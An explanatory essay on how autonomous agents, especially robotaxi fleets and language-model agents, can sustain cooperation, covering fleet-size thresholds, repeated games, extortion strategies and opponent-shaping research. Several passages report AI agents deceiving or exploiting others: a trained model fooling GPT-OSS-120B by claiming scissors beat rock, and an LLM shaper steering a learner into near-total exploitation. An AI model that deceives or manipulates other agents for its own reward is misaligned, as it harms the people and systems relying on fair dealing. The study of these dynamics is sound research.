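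Co-players also keep learning. An independent learner's estimates stay accurate only while the environment behaves as it did in training, and another learner changes that environment whenever it changes its own behaviour. Piche and colleagues tested a fixed agent by freezing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and training a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to maximise its own reward against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the large model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B was running at its low reasoning setting, so it might have been harder to fool at a higher one. But any company that releases a fixed policy gives its competitors the same opportunity to train against it. If a company keeps retraining instead, its co-players may have changed by the time it has learned a good response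 to them. Some single-agent learning algorithms try to anticipate such changes.

Even co-players that were not written to exploit anyone may follow a different convention. Three of Gallego's four Cleanup runs with the fairness target produced rotas. In the fourth, all the agents cleaned together when waste passed a threshold, then went back to eating. Either rule works if every agent follows it. Suppose five agents in one game followed the rota and five followed the threshold rule. The rota would keep at least one agent cleaning all the time, so the waste might never reach the threshold, in which case the other five would eat without ever cleaning. This would look like free-riding to the agents on the rota, though neither program was written to free-ride.

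### How large a fleet has to be

Between one agent and all of them is the fleet. Suppose that ten cars share a stretch of road, and that each can pay 1 to create a benefit of 3, which all ten share equally. Paying might mean keeping a longer gap, and the benefit might be smoother traffic. This is a public-goods game, and Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, give its payoffs in general form. With n players, a cost of c and a multiplier of r, and with j of the other players paying, a player gets

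rc(j + 1)/n − c if it pays, and rcj/n if it does not.

With n = 10, c = 1 and r = 3, a car that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.3 of the 3 it creates for the group. It loses 0.7, while the group gains 2. The car's loss is the same however many others contribute. If each car has a separate owner who considers only that car's payoff, no car contributes and each gets 0, though each would have gained 2 if all had contributed.

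If a company owns several of the ten cars, it gets back 0.3 for each car it owns whenever one of them pays. With three cars it gets back 0.9, which is less than the cost, and with four it gets back 1.2, which is more.

| Cars in the fleet, all paying | Fleet's total gain | Gain per fleet car | Gain per car outside the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
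| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | none outside |

The fleet gains by paying only if it owns at least four of the ten cars. Four is also the minimum viable coalition in this game, but a coalition of four separate owners would be fragile because any one of them could stop paying and get 0.9 from the other three instead of 0.2. A single owner who stopped one of four cars from paying would save 1 and lose 1.2 across the fleet. Common ownership therefore removes the need for an enforceable agreement among the four cars. The arrangement is still unfair, since the cars outside the fleet gain more than the cars inside it at every fleet size.

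In general, a fleet's share of the cars must be greater than 1/r, where r is the multiplier, however many cars there are. With the same multiplier of 3, a fleet in a city of 10,000 cars would need at least 3,334 of them. With a multiplier of 1.5, it would need more than two-thirds of all cars, and with a multiplier of 20, a little over 5%. Only the cars that benefit count towards the total. If smoother traffic helps only the cars just behind, a company with 3% of the city's cars could still pass the threshold outside a railway station at midnight, when more than a third of the cars there might be its own.

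The incentive to pay also depends on how ownership of the remaining cars is divided. Two fleets of five would each gain by paying regardless of what the other did, so there would be no dilemma. Five fleets of two would each get back only 0.6 per payment, so none would pay. The calculation also overstates the company's gain, because it counts a minute saved by a passenger as a minute gained by the owner. A company that can't turn the saved time into higher fares or more bookings needs a larger share than the formula gives.

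### Meeting again

A small fleet or a single car may still have reason to cooperate if what it does now affects how others treat it later. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the probability δ that the same two players meet again after each meeting plays the same role in the calculations as the discount factor.

One form of conditional cooperation is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. Against a player who follows this rule, steady cooperation earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defection earns 5 once and then 1 at every later meeting, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperation does at least as well if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

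Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving. According to Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, it won political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1980 computer tournament, which had 14 submitted strategies, a random player and 200 rounds per match. Because tit-for-tat forgives, an opponent can defect, cooperate during one round of punishment, and then defect again. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) sets out the returns from the three plans. With these payoffs, alternating brings 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which adds up to 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.

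| Chance of meeting again | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At 0.6, permanent retaliation gives a self-interested partner enough reason to cooperate, but tit-for-tat does not. Permanent retaliation is dangerous wherever players can misread each other, though, because one misread brake light would end cooperation for good. The best rule depends on the strategies of the other players. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. The calculations also assume that the players don't know which meeting will be their last. If both knew, neither would have anything to lose by defecting in it, so neither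 would have a reason to cooperate in the meeting before it, and so on back to the first.

Strangers in traffic are far less likely to meet again than either threshold requires. If a commuter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the same car again, cooperation is worth 3.003 and defection 5.001, even assuming the two would recognise each other. Son and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of 32 learning agents, each playing against partners drawn at random from its neighbours in a network. The payoffs made cooperation easy to sustain, with a threshold of only 1/5, and each agent could see its partner's previous move. Even so, in one type of network, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once agents had more than about six neighbours on average. Son and colleagues explain that having more possible partners has the same effect as a lower chance of meeting again.

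People often cooperate more than this arithmetic predicts. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, note that people cooperate even in anonymous games played only once. In their own experiments, larger groups cooperated more in a public-goods game and less in a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The thresholds therefore show when self-interest alone can support cooperation, but people also cooperate for other reasons, as when a driver lets a stranger merge.

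### A fleet that people recognise

The commuter may meet the company's robotaxis every morning, even if she never meets the same one twice. If the cars carry the company's markings and run the same policy, whatever she learns from one applies to the next. To her the whole fleet is a single player, and the chance of meeting it again could easily be above 2/3. A car that pushes in front of her saves a few seconds but may make her less willing for weeks to let in the company's cars. This gives the company a selfish reason for courtesy that the driver of an unmarked car doesn't have.

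However, although this commuter can recognize the company's cars, they usually can't tell her from anybody else, so they can't withdraw cooperation from her alone. If she keeps cutting in, the company could make its cars less accommodating to everyone, but she would bear only a tiny part of that punishment. For her, each encounter is close to a one-off game in which she has nothing to lose. And if the cars always give way, every driver can see from their markings which cars will brake.

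Son and colleagues have some evidence that being recognisable can be a disadvantage. In their second set of simulations, agents chose their own partners. Cooperation became common when agents could see a partner's last move but not its identity. When they could see both, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. Son and colleagues suggest that selfish agents could now pick out partners that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see a partner's last five or ten moves, cooperation recovered to more than 50%, and identity no longer made a clear difference. The simulations identified individual agents, and Son and colleagues leave group identity to later research, so applying the result to a fleet is an analogy. It suggests that markings help a company whose cars are known to respond when others take advantage of them, but harm one whose cars are known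 to yield every time.

### How much one player can enforce

The folk theorem in game theory covers repeated games in which players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future. In these games, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce can be stable, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure at least 1 by defecting, so an average of 3 each can be stable, as can 3.5 for one player and 2 for the other. Permanent defection can also be stable. The theorem shows that selfish players can cooperate, but it gives the designer of one agent no way to choose among the stable outcomes.

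In 2012 a physicist and a mathematician found that one player has more power than this suggests. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described what they called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one looks only at the last round and cooperates with a probability that depends on which of the four outcomes occurred. If she chooses the four probabilities correctly, she forces a fixed linear relation between her long-run average and her opponent's, whatever he does. (The name comes from the proof, in which a determinant becomes zero.)

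For example, Press and Dyson's formulas give one player a strategy that fixes her opponent's average payoff at 2. She cooperates with probability 3/4 after both have cooperated, 1/2 after she alone has defected, and 1/4 after the other two outcomes. If he always defects, she cooperates a quarter of the time, and he averages ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. If he always cooperates, she settles into cooperating two-thirds of the time, and he averages ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2. Press and Dyson prove that he averages 2 whatever strategy he uses, even one with a longer memory. By the same method she could hold him to any average from 1 to 3. But she can't fix her own average, which in this example is 0.75 if he always defects and 3.67 if he always cooperates.

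She can also extort him by making her gain above 1 a set multiple of his. With a multiple of 3, his best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives her about 3.73 and him 1.91. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with a multiple of 1. An opponent who blindly improves his own score will give in to extortion, but one who understands what she is doing may refuse, lowering both their scores, in the hope that she will relent. If both demand a multiple of 3, both must average 1, the same as if they had always defected.

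The evidence on how people react to extortion is mixed. Hilbe and colleagues mention an experiment in which people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, although full cooperation would have paid them best in both cases. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer. In those games, more than half of the extortionate players averaged above the payoff for mutual cooperation.

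Each player has less power when there are more players. Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory to groups and to alliances whose members share a strategy, much like a fleet. In the ten-car game, a single car can still be fair by cooperating with a probability equal to the fraction of the other nine that cooperated in the last round. Its expected average payoff then matches the others' average to within 1/M after M rounds. This keeps the group as a whole from exploiting it, but the car can't make anyone else cooperate, and if nobody else does, it will soon stop too.

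A single car also has little power to deter others from stopping payment. A car that stops paying saves 0.7 per round. If one other car stops in retaliation, the first car loses only 0.3, and so does every car that is still paying. Three cars would have to stop before the first was worse off than if it had kept paying. By the formulas of Hilbe and colleagues, a fleet needs five of the ten cars to fix the average payoff of the cars outside it, and even then it can only fix it between 0.9 and 1.1. It needs seven to demand an unlimited multiple of the others' gains, whereas a lone car can demand at most about 1.6 times their gains.

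All of these results assume that the same players keep meeting, that none of them can leave, and that each can see whether the others cooperated. They also assume that everyone knows the payoffs and that only the strategist's long-run average payoff matters to it. Ten cars on a road disperse within minutes, and a driver can't always tell whether another driver left a gap out of courtesy or just reacted slowly. Sellers that watch one another's prices in the same market every day fit these assumptions much better.

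## Training one agent to draw cooperation from others

Tit-for-tat and the zero-determinant strategies are rules for games with two moves, labelled "cooperate" and "defect". In a Markov game these labels apply only to whole policies, so an agent first has to work out whether its co-player has defected. Researchers have found several ways to train an agent to do this, and other training methods that influence what the co-player learns.

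### Conditional cooperation within a single game

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to Markov games. Their agent plays one game with a partner it has never met, so it must detect defection and respond before the game ends. It works as follows:

1. Before the game, two copies of the agent train together in simulation. When each copy maximises its own reward, they learn a defecting policy. When each maximises the sum of both rewards, they learn a cooperative one.
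2. The agent starts the real game with the cooperative policy. If the co-player does something that a cooperative player would not have done in its place, the agent simulates many continuations from the actual action and many from the cooperative one. The difference in the co-player's average reward is its gain from deviating.
3. The agent adds this gain to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent calculates how many steps of defection would cost the co-player more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1.
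4. It follows the defecting policy for that many steps, then resets the total and cooperates again.

In an invented example, a co-player gains 1 point by deviating, α is 2, and each step of mutual defection costs the co-player 0.1 points compared with cooperation. The agent then defects for 21 steps, so the co-player loses 2.1 points, just over α times its gain. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if the estimates are exact and the threat of defection is large enough, even a co-player that knows the agent's whole strategy does best by cooperating.

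The agent played a test version of Coins in which taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour costs that player 2. The table compares the agent with three simpler strategies. The third column shows how much worse each strategy does against a defector than another defector would. The last column shows how much a co-player gains by always cooperating with the strategy instead of always defecting.

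| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Against a defector | Co-player's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Conditional cooperation | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only conditional cooperation made it worthwhile for the co-player to cooperate. The agent that retaliated permanently did no better than one that always defected, because it treated any departure from its own cooperative policy as a betrayal, even a different route to the same coin. The conditional agent measured what the co-player gained, so a harmless detour added nothing to the total. The pattern was the same in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the players do best by hitting the ball gently back and forth.

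Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze each strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it in Coins. The learner took every coin it could when its partner always cooperated or always defected, but it learned to cooperate with the conditional agent. Both players then scored more, so even a designer who cared only about the agent's own score would prefer conditional cooperation to selfishness. The researchers could not repeat this in Pong because training was unstable.

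The designer has to know the co-player's rewards to run the simulations in the second step, and also has to decide what counts as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich use the highest combined score, which is reasonable for two identical players but less so for a robotaxi and a loaded lorry. The threshold and α both involve trade-offs. A high threshold tolerates errors in the estimates but lets small defections go unpunished, while a large α deters more defection but makes every false alarm more harmful.

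### Caring about a partner in a Stag Hunt

A simpler change is enough in some Stag Hunts, where the players' only motive to defect is fear. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave a single agent the reward

U = (1 − α)R₁ + αR₂

where R₁ is its own reward, R₂ is its partner's, and α now measures how much it cares about the partner. With α at 0.5 it weighs both equally.

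Suppose each player in a Stag Hunt gets 2 if both hunt the stag, 1 for foraging whatever the other does, and −2 for hunting alone. A selfish player who thinks its partner will hunt with probability p expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is above 3/4. A player with α at 0.5 averages the two players' payoffs, which gives −0.5 when only one player hunts. It expects 2p − 0.5(1 − p) from hunting and −0.5p + (1 − p) from foraging, so it hunts if p is above 3/8.

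Two selfish players who each start out thinking the other is as likely to hunt as not will forage, and each will become more certain that the other won't hunt. A caring player with the same starting belief hunts from the start. Its selfish partner sees this, and after enough rounds may estimate the chance that the caring player will hunt at more than 3/4, at which point the partner starts to hunt for its own benefit. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that caring more about the partner always widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to mutual hunting, even if only one player does. In their simulations of the two-player game, one caring agent was almost as effective as two.

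The effect was less reliable with five players. One caring agent made a large difference at the centre of a star-shaped network, where every other agent played only with it, but not when all five played with one another. In another game, where everyone's result depended on the player who worked least, the players coordinated poorly even when all five cared about one another.

The effect also depended on how easily the partner could discover the benefits of cooperation. In a game where two players could pick young plants for 1 point or let them ripen and earn 2 points each, one patient agent helped the other learn to wait. In a gridworld Stag Hunt, the stag chased whichever agent was nearest. Early in training, that agent usually ran into the stag alone, lost points and learned to keep away, so rewarding one agent for its partner's points as well as its own had little effect.

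Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a caring agent if the game also involves greed, and that selfish play is better if the partner isn't adaptive enough to learn to hunt. An engineer using this method would therefore need to know which game the cars were playing.

### Shaping a co-player's learning

The learner in Coins learned to cooperate because the conditional agent made cooperation rewarding, although nobody had trained that agent to influence a learner. Shaping trains an agent to have this influence. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017).

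Suppose each policy has one adjustable number, x for the controlled agent and y for the co-player, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An independent learner changes x in the direction that raises V₁ and treats y as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the co-player is about to take a learning step of its own,

Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y

where η is the co-player's learning rate. It then chooses x to maximise V₁(x, y + Δy), its reward after that step. For a small step, this is approximately V₁(x, y) + Δy ∂V₁/∂y. Differentiating with respect to x gives

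∂V₁/∂x + η (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)(∂V₁/∂y) + Δy ∂²V₁/∂x∂y

An independent learner follows only the first term. The second is the shaping term, in which ∂²V₂/∂x∂y measures how a change in x alters what the co-player learns, and ∂V₁/∂y measures how much the controlled agent benefits from a change in the co-player's policy. Foerster and colleagues dropped the third term to focus on shaping.

A two-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows the difference. Suppose the controlled agent cooperates in the first round. In the second, it cooperates with probability x if the co-player cooperated in the first round, and otherwise defects. The co-player cooperates in the first round with probability y and always defects in the second. Their expected totals are

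V₁ = 1 + 3y − xy

V₂ = y(4 + 4x) + 6(1 − y)

When x and y both start at ½, an independent learner follows only its own gradient, ∂V₁/∂x = −y = −0.5. Rewarding the co-player in the second round lowers its own payoff, so it lowers x and becomes less generous. A LOLA agent adds the shaping term η × 4 × (3 − x), which is 1.0 if η is 0.1. The third term is zero at this point, so the total is +0.5 and the LOLA agent raises x. The co-player's own gradient is 4x − 2, so once x rises above ½, the co-player learns to cooperate in the first round.

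In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat, whereas two independent learners end up defecting. But to calculate the shaping term, a LOLA agent needs its co-player's current policy, rewards, learning rule and learning rate. A car company has none of this information about another company's software. According to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Foerster and colleagues also tried replacing the co-player's parameters with a model of the co-player. The agent then no longer needs the co-player's actual policy, but it still needs the rewards, learning rule and learning rate.

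LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Each tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it, behaviour that *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant". As a result, the agents can move away from outcomes where learning should settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the third term, which is essential for stable learning, but its method still needs the same information about the co-player.

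### Agents that adapt during a game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a model of how the co-player learns. Its agents are sequence models, networks that choose each action based on the whole history of the game so far. Such a network can learn "in context", meaning its behaviour adapts as the history grows while its parameters stay fixed. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt.

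The agents played Prisoner's Dilemmas of 100 rounds. In half the games, an agent faced another learning agent. In the other half it faced a randomly generated strategy with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nothing told the agent which kind of opponent it had. Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues explain why in four steps:

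1. They trained an agent against the random strategies alone. Because these vary so much, no fixed policy does well against all of them. The agent learned to identify its opponent during the game and move to the best response.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It rewarded cooperation just enough for the adaptive agent to keep cooperating, and took most of the gains for itself.
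3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during a game, and training then strengthened this tendency from one game to the next, until both mostly cooperated.
4. The mixed training does all this at once. The random strategies keep the agents adaptive, which leaves them open to extortion, and games between two learners turn the mutual extortion into cooperation.

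In the third step, each agent responds to the other's pressure by cooperating more, so neither stays at its original demand. This doesn't contradict Press and Dyson, whose two extortionists hold each other to the payoff for mutual defection, because those extortionists follow fixed rules.

Two further tests support the explanation. The agents ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were facing, which removed the need to work it out from the opponent's behaviour. They also defected when they had trained only against each other. The cooperative result held for two quite different learning algorithms.

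A company could apply part of this approach by itself, since it chooses its own agent's training opponents. It can't decide how a rival's agent trains, though, and in these experiments both learners had the same varied opponents. Weis and colleagues argue that the approach suits large AI models because they already learn in context and train on varied data. So far the evidence comes from small networks in a single two-player game.

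### Shaping between language models

Another reason LOLA is impractical for language models is that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a method they call ShapeLLM, which needs no derivatives of the co-player's learning. It builds on earlier work in which an agent learns to shape others by trial and error.

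Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters. They played five episodes of 20 rounds. The co-player, an independent learner, updated its policy after each episode to raise its own reward. The shaper updated only after all five, to raise its total reward across them. Its prompt included a running count of each outcome, which gave it indirect evidence of how the co-player was changing. Because its reward covered several of the co-player's updates, the shaper could learn to accept less reward in one episode if that changed the co-player's behaviour in the next.

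The table shows the average reward per round after training. The Prisoner's Dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
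| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| "Cooperative" Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper came close to the maximum payoff of 4 by defecting against a co-player that nearly always cooperated. The co-player's learning left it worse off than always defecting, which would have earned it at least 1. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a time to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. It had similar success against co-players that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an independent learner a count of earlier outcomes in the episode did not produce the same effect in this game, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success.

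In the last row, a shaper led a selfish co-player with ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs to cooperate. But Garcia Segura and colleagues had raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Exploiting a cooperator still yielded 4, so the shaper no longer had any reason for greed, and its payoffs were those of a Stag Hunt. The result shows that an agent which already prefers mutual cooperation can teach it to a selfish learner, but not that a self-interested agent would choose to. The first row suggests that such an agent would exploit the learner instead.

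The altered payoff could still be useful to a designer, who can train an agent on any reward. Measured in the original payoffs, the cooperative shaper earned about 3 per round, much more than the 1 that two independent learners get. A company interested only in profit would still have reason to prefer the exploitative shaper, which earned 3.96. But when the researchers trained a shaper on the sum of both players' payoffs, it settled into cooperating while its co-player defected. That reward makes cooperating worthwhile even with a defector, so the shaper has no reason to stop.

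Piche and colleagues set out to train language models that cooperate without being exploitable. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which relies on a quantity called the advantage, the amount by which an action turns out better than expected. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment strengthens it in proportion to

A₁ + βγA₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

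where A₂ is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. If things have gone well for the agent lately, the extra term favours actions that help the co-player. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the co-player. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and benefits the co-player by 3, and βγ is 0.1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the agent becomes slightly more likely to do the favour again. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.1, and it becomes much less likely to. Over many games this should teach the agent to return favours and to punish harm.

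In Trust-and-Split, the bargaining game with hidden hands, agents with this training scored as follows per round:

| Agent's training | With a partner of its own kind | With a partner trained on the sum | With a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

Against a selfish partner, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment scored only 1.3 less than a selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 10 less. The Advantage Alignment agent gained 14.1 when paired with another such agent. Results were similar in a second bargaining game, where players divide hats, books and balls of known value without talking. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, and selfish agents averaged 82.5. Prompting an untrained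 model to play something like tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in either bargaining game.

Piche and colleagues then repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed, using a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment. The selfish model they trained against it found no way to cheat and learned to cooperate. This matters for any company that releases a fixed policy.

Training is less dependable than these averages suggest. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a different model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs every player's advantages during training, so the designer has to know or assume what the other players value. After training, the agent needs only its own observations, so a company could train its agent against simulated rivals and then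 release it among real ones, if the simulated rivals had realistic interests.

### Learning from one's own reward

A recent method avoids assumptions about the co-player's rewards by having the agent imagine itself in the co-player's position. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start with an ordinary estimate Q of how good an outcome is for the agent. They also train a model that predicts how the co-player will respond to each of the agent's possible actions. The agent then evaluates each action by

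Q(own action, co-player's action) + αQ(co-player's predicted action, own action)

The second part is the agent's estimate of what it would get if the roles were swapped, so that the agent acted as the co-player is likely to act and the co-player did what the agent is considering.

Suppose α is 1, the game is a single Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the agent predicts cooperation. Cooperating is worth 3 to the agent and 3 with the roles swapped, for a total of 6. Defecting is worth 4 to the agent but 0 with the roles swapped, for a total of 4, so the agent cooperates. If the role-swapped payoff is subtracted instead of added, the totals become 0 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, and the agent learns to defect.

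An agent that uses only the plus sign, always adding the other agent's payoff to its own, can be exploited. When it predicts that the other will defect, it counts cooperating as worth 0 + 4 and defecting as worth 1 + 1, so it keeps cooperating. Against a selfish learner using PPO, a standard training algorithm, it averaged 0.7 per round while the learner averaged 3.7.

Morri and colleagues train a cooperative policy and a defecting one and switch between them, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich do. The agent keeps a running total of how far the co-player's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative player. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps and then starts again. The total never goes below zero, so a co-player can't use earlier good behaviour to offset later defection. The main difference from Lerer and Peysakhovich's 2017 method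 is that the agent measures its own loss, which it can observe, instead of the co-player's gain.

The table shows the two players' combined reward per round in three games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also gets a bonus of 2, and the other player loses 2.

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pre-trained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning | Maximum |
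|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

A single agent thus brought a selfish learner to almost full cooperation in the first two games, even when both were learning at the same time. This is close to what a company with one agent needs, but the agent could see the full state of the game and everything the co-player did. Morri and colleagues say that the agent needs no access to the co-player's policy, yet their training formula averages over the co-player's action probabilities, which a company would have to estimate. Swapping roles also works only if both players have the same actions available and similar interests. Their payoffs can differ, and pairs of these agents still cooperated when they did, but a car and a pedestrian would be much harder to swap.

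Switching helped less in a two-player version of Cleanup, where each player can fire a beam that puts the other out of action for five rounds. The combined reward was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with a switching agent, and 18 with an agent that always followed the cooperative policy, although these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent tried to use the beam about five times as often as cooperative agents did with each other. Firing the beam and being hit by it probably took up time that both players could have spent cleaning.

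None of these methods would be needed if the players agreed to exchange information about their rewards. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), each agent sends its reward to its neighbours when a step has gone at least as well as it expected. Each neighbour subtracts the number it received from its own average reward and sends back the result, which the sender adds to its reward and the neighbour subtracts from its own. If a defector reports 5 to a neighbour averaging 0, the defector ends up with 0 and the neighbour with 5, so the defector gains nothing from exploiting its neighbour. Because the correction is calculated from the rewards themselves, it still works if all rewards double. But every agent has to run the protocol and report honestly, and one company can't require that of another.

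### Playing with strangers

Most of the tests so far paired an agent with a copy of itself or with one kind of learner. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-player games that DeepMind released in 2021, tests agents among unfamiliar players. Researchers train a group of agents in one of the games by any method they like. The evaluators then place some of those agents in the game with background players that DeepMind trained separately. The score is the average reward of the agents under test. These agents are the majority in some scenarios and a small minority in others, like the first few cars a company puts on the road.

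In a 2023 public contest using Melting Pot, several entries scored higher than the organisers' own baseline agents. This shows that agents can get better at dealing with strangers, but not necessarily that they cooperate more, because the score leaves out the background players' rewards. In some games, an agent could do well by exploiting trusting strangers. The background players also follow fixed policies, so an agent gains nothing by teaching them. In a later, similar test in OpenSocialJax with a mixed team of five language models, the only cooperator, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped leaving apples to regrow.

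Larger groups pose difficulties besides unfamiliarity. Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and can aim its punishment at that player. A car on a busy road can seldom identify a defector or punish only that one. The experiments by Garcia Segura, Weis, Piche and their colleagues all used two players too.

Shaping also requires a co-player that learns from its encounters with the controlled agent. The software in a rival's car may not change between updates. Even if the rival retrains it on recordings from the road, encounters with any one company's cars may be too small a fraction of the data to affect what the software learns. Conditional cooperation can protect an agent even from a co-player that never learns, but it can make such a co-player more cooperative only if the co-player's policy already responds to how others behave.

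A company may be tempted to exploit co-players that learn quickly. Even the agents that Piche and colleagues trained to be cooperative earned 44.9 per round against unconditional cooperators, who earned 37.1. ShapeLLM produced an agent that almost completely exploited its co-player in one experiment and an agent that reliably cooperated in another. The main difference between the two was one number in the shaper's own payoff table, which its co-player could not see.

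## Right of way between automated cars

In late October 2026, bystanders in Austin, Texas, filmed driverless taxis from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox blocking one another on a narrow street. The lane changes that Chung and colleagues analysed include no encounters between two automated cars, so videos like this one are a rare source of evidence about how different companies' cars respond to each other.

### The Austin stand-off

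The fullest account is *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Cars were parked along both sides of the street. The Waymo and the Cybercab were heading the same way, but the Cybercab was stuck behind a parked car. The Waymo drove down the clear middle of the road and met the Zoox coming towards it. The Zoox backed up a little at a time until a parked vehicle blocked it. The Waymo followed closely all the way, although by then it had enough space to drive past. The video ends before any of the cars gets free.

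Other accounts differ. 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news portal, says it was the Cybercab that reversed, moving back and forth without breaking the deadlock. *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street*, from the local radio station 610 KONA, dates the event to 25 October and says the Waymo had driven around a stopped Cybercab before meeting the Zoox. None of the three reports includes a comment from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla.

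Such meetings are likely to become more common. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months. If two fleets are spread evenly over the same streets, the number of meetings between them is proportional to the product of their sizes. Tesla's growth alone would then have multiplied its meetings with Waymo's cars by about 36.

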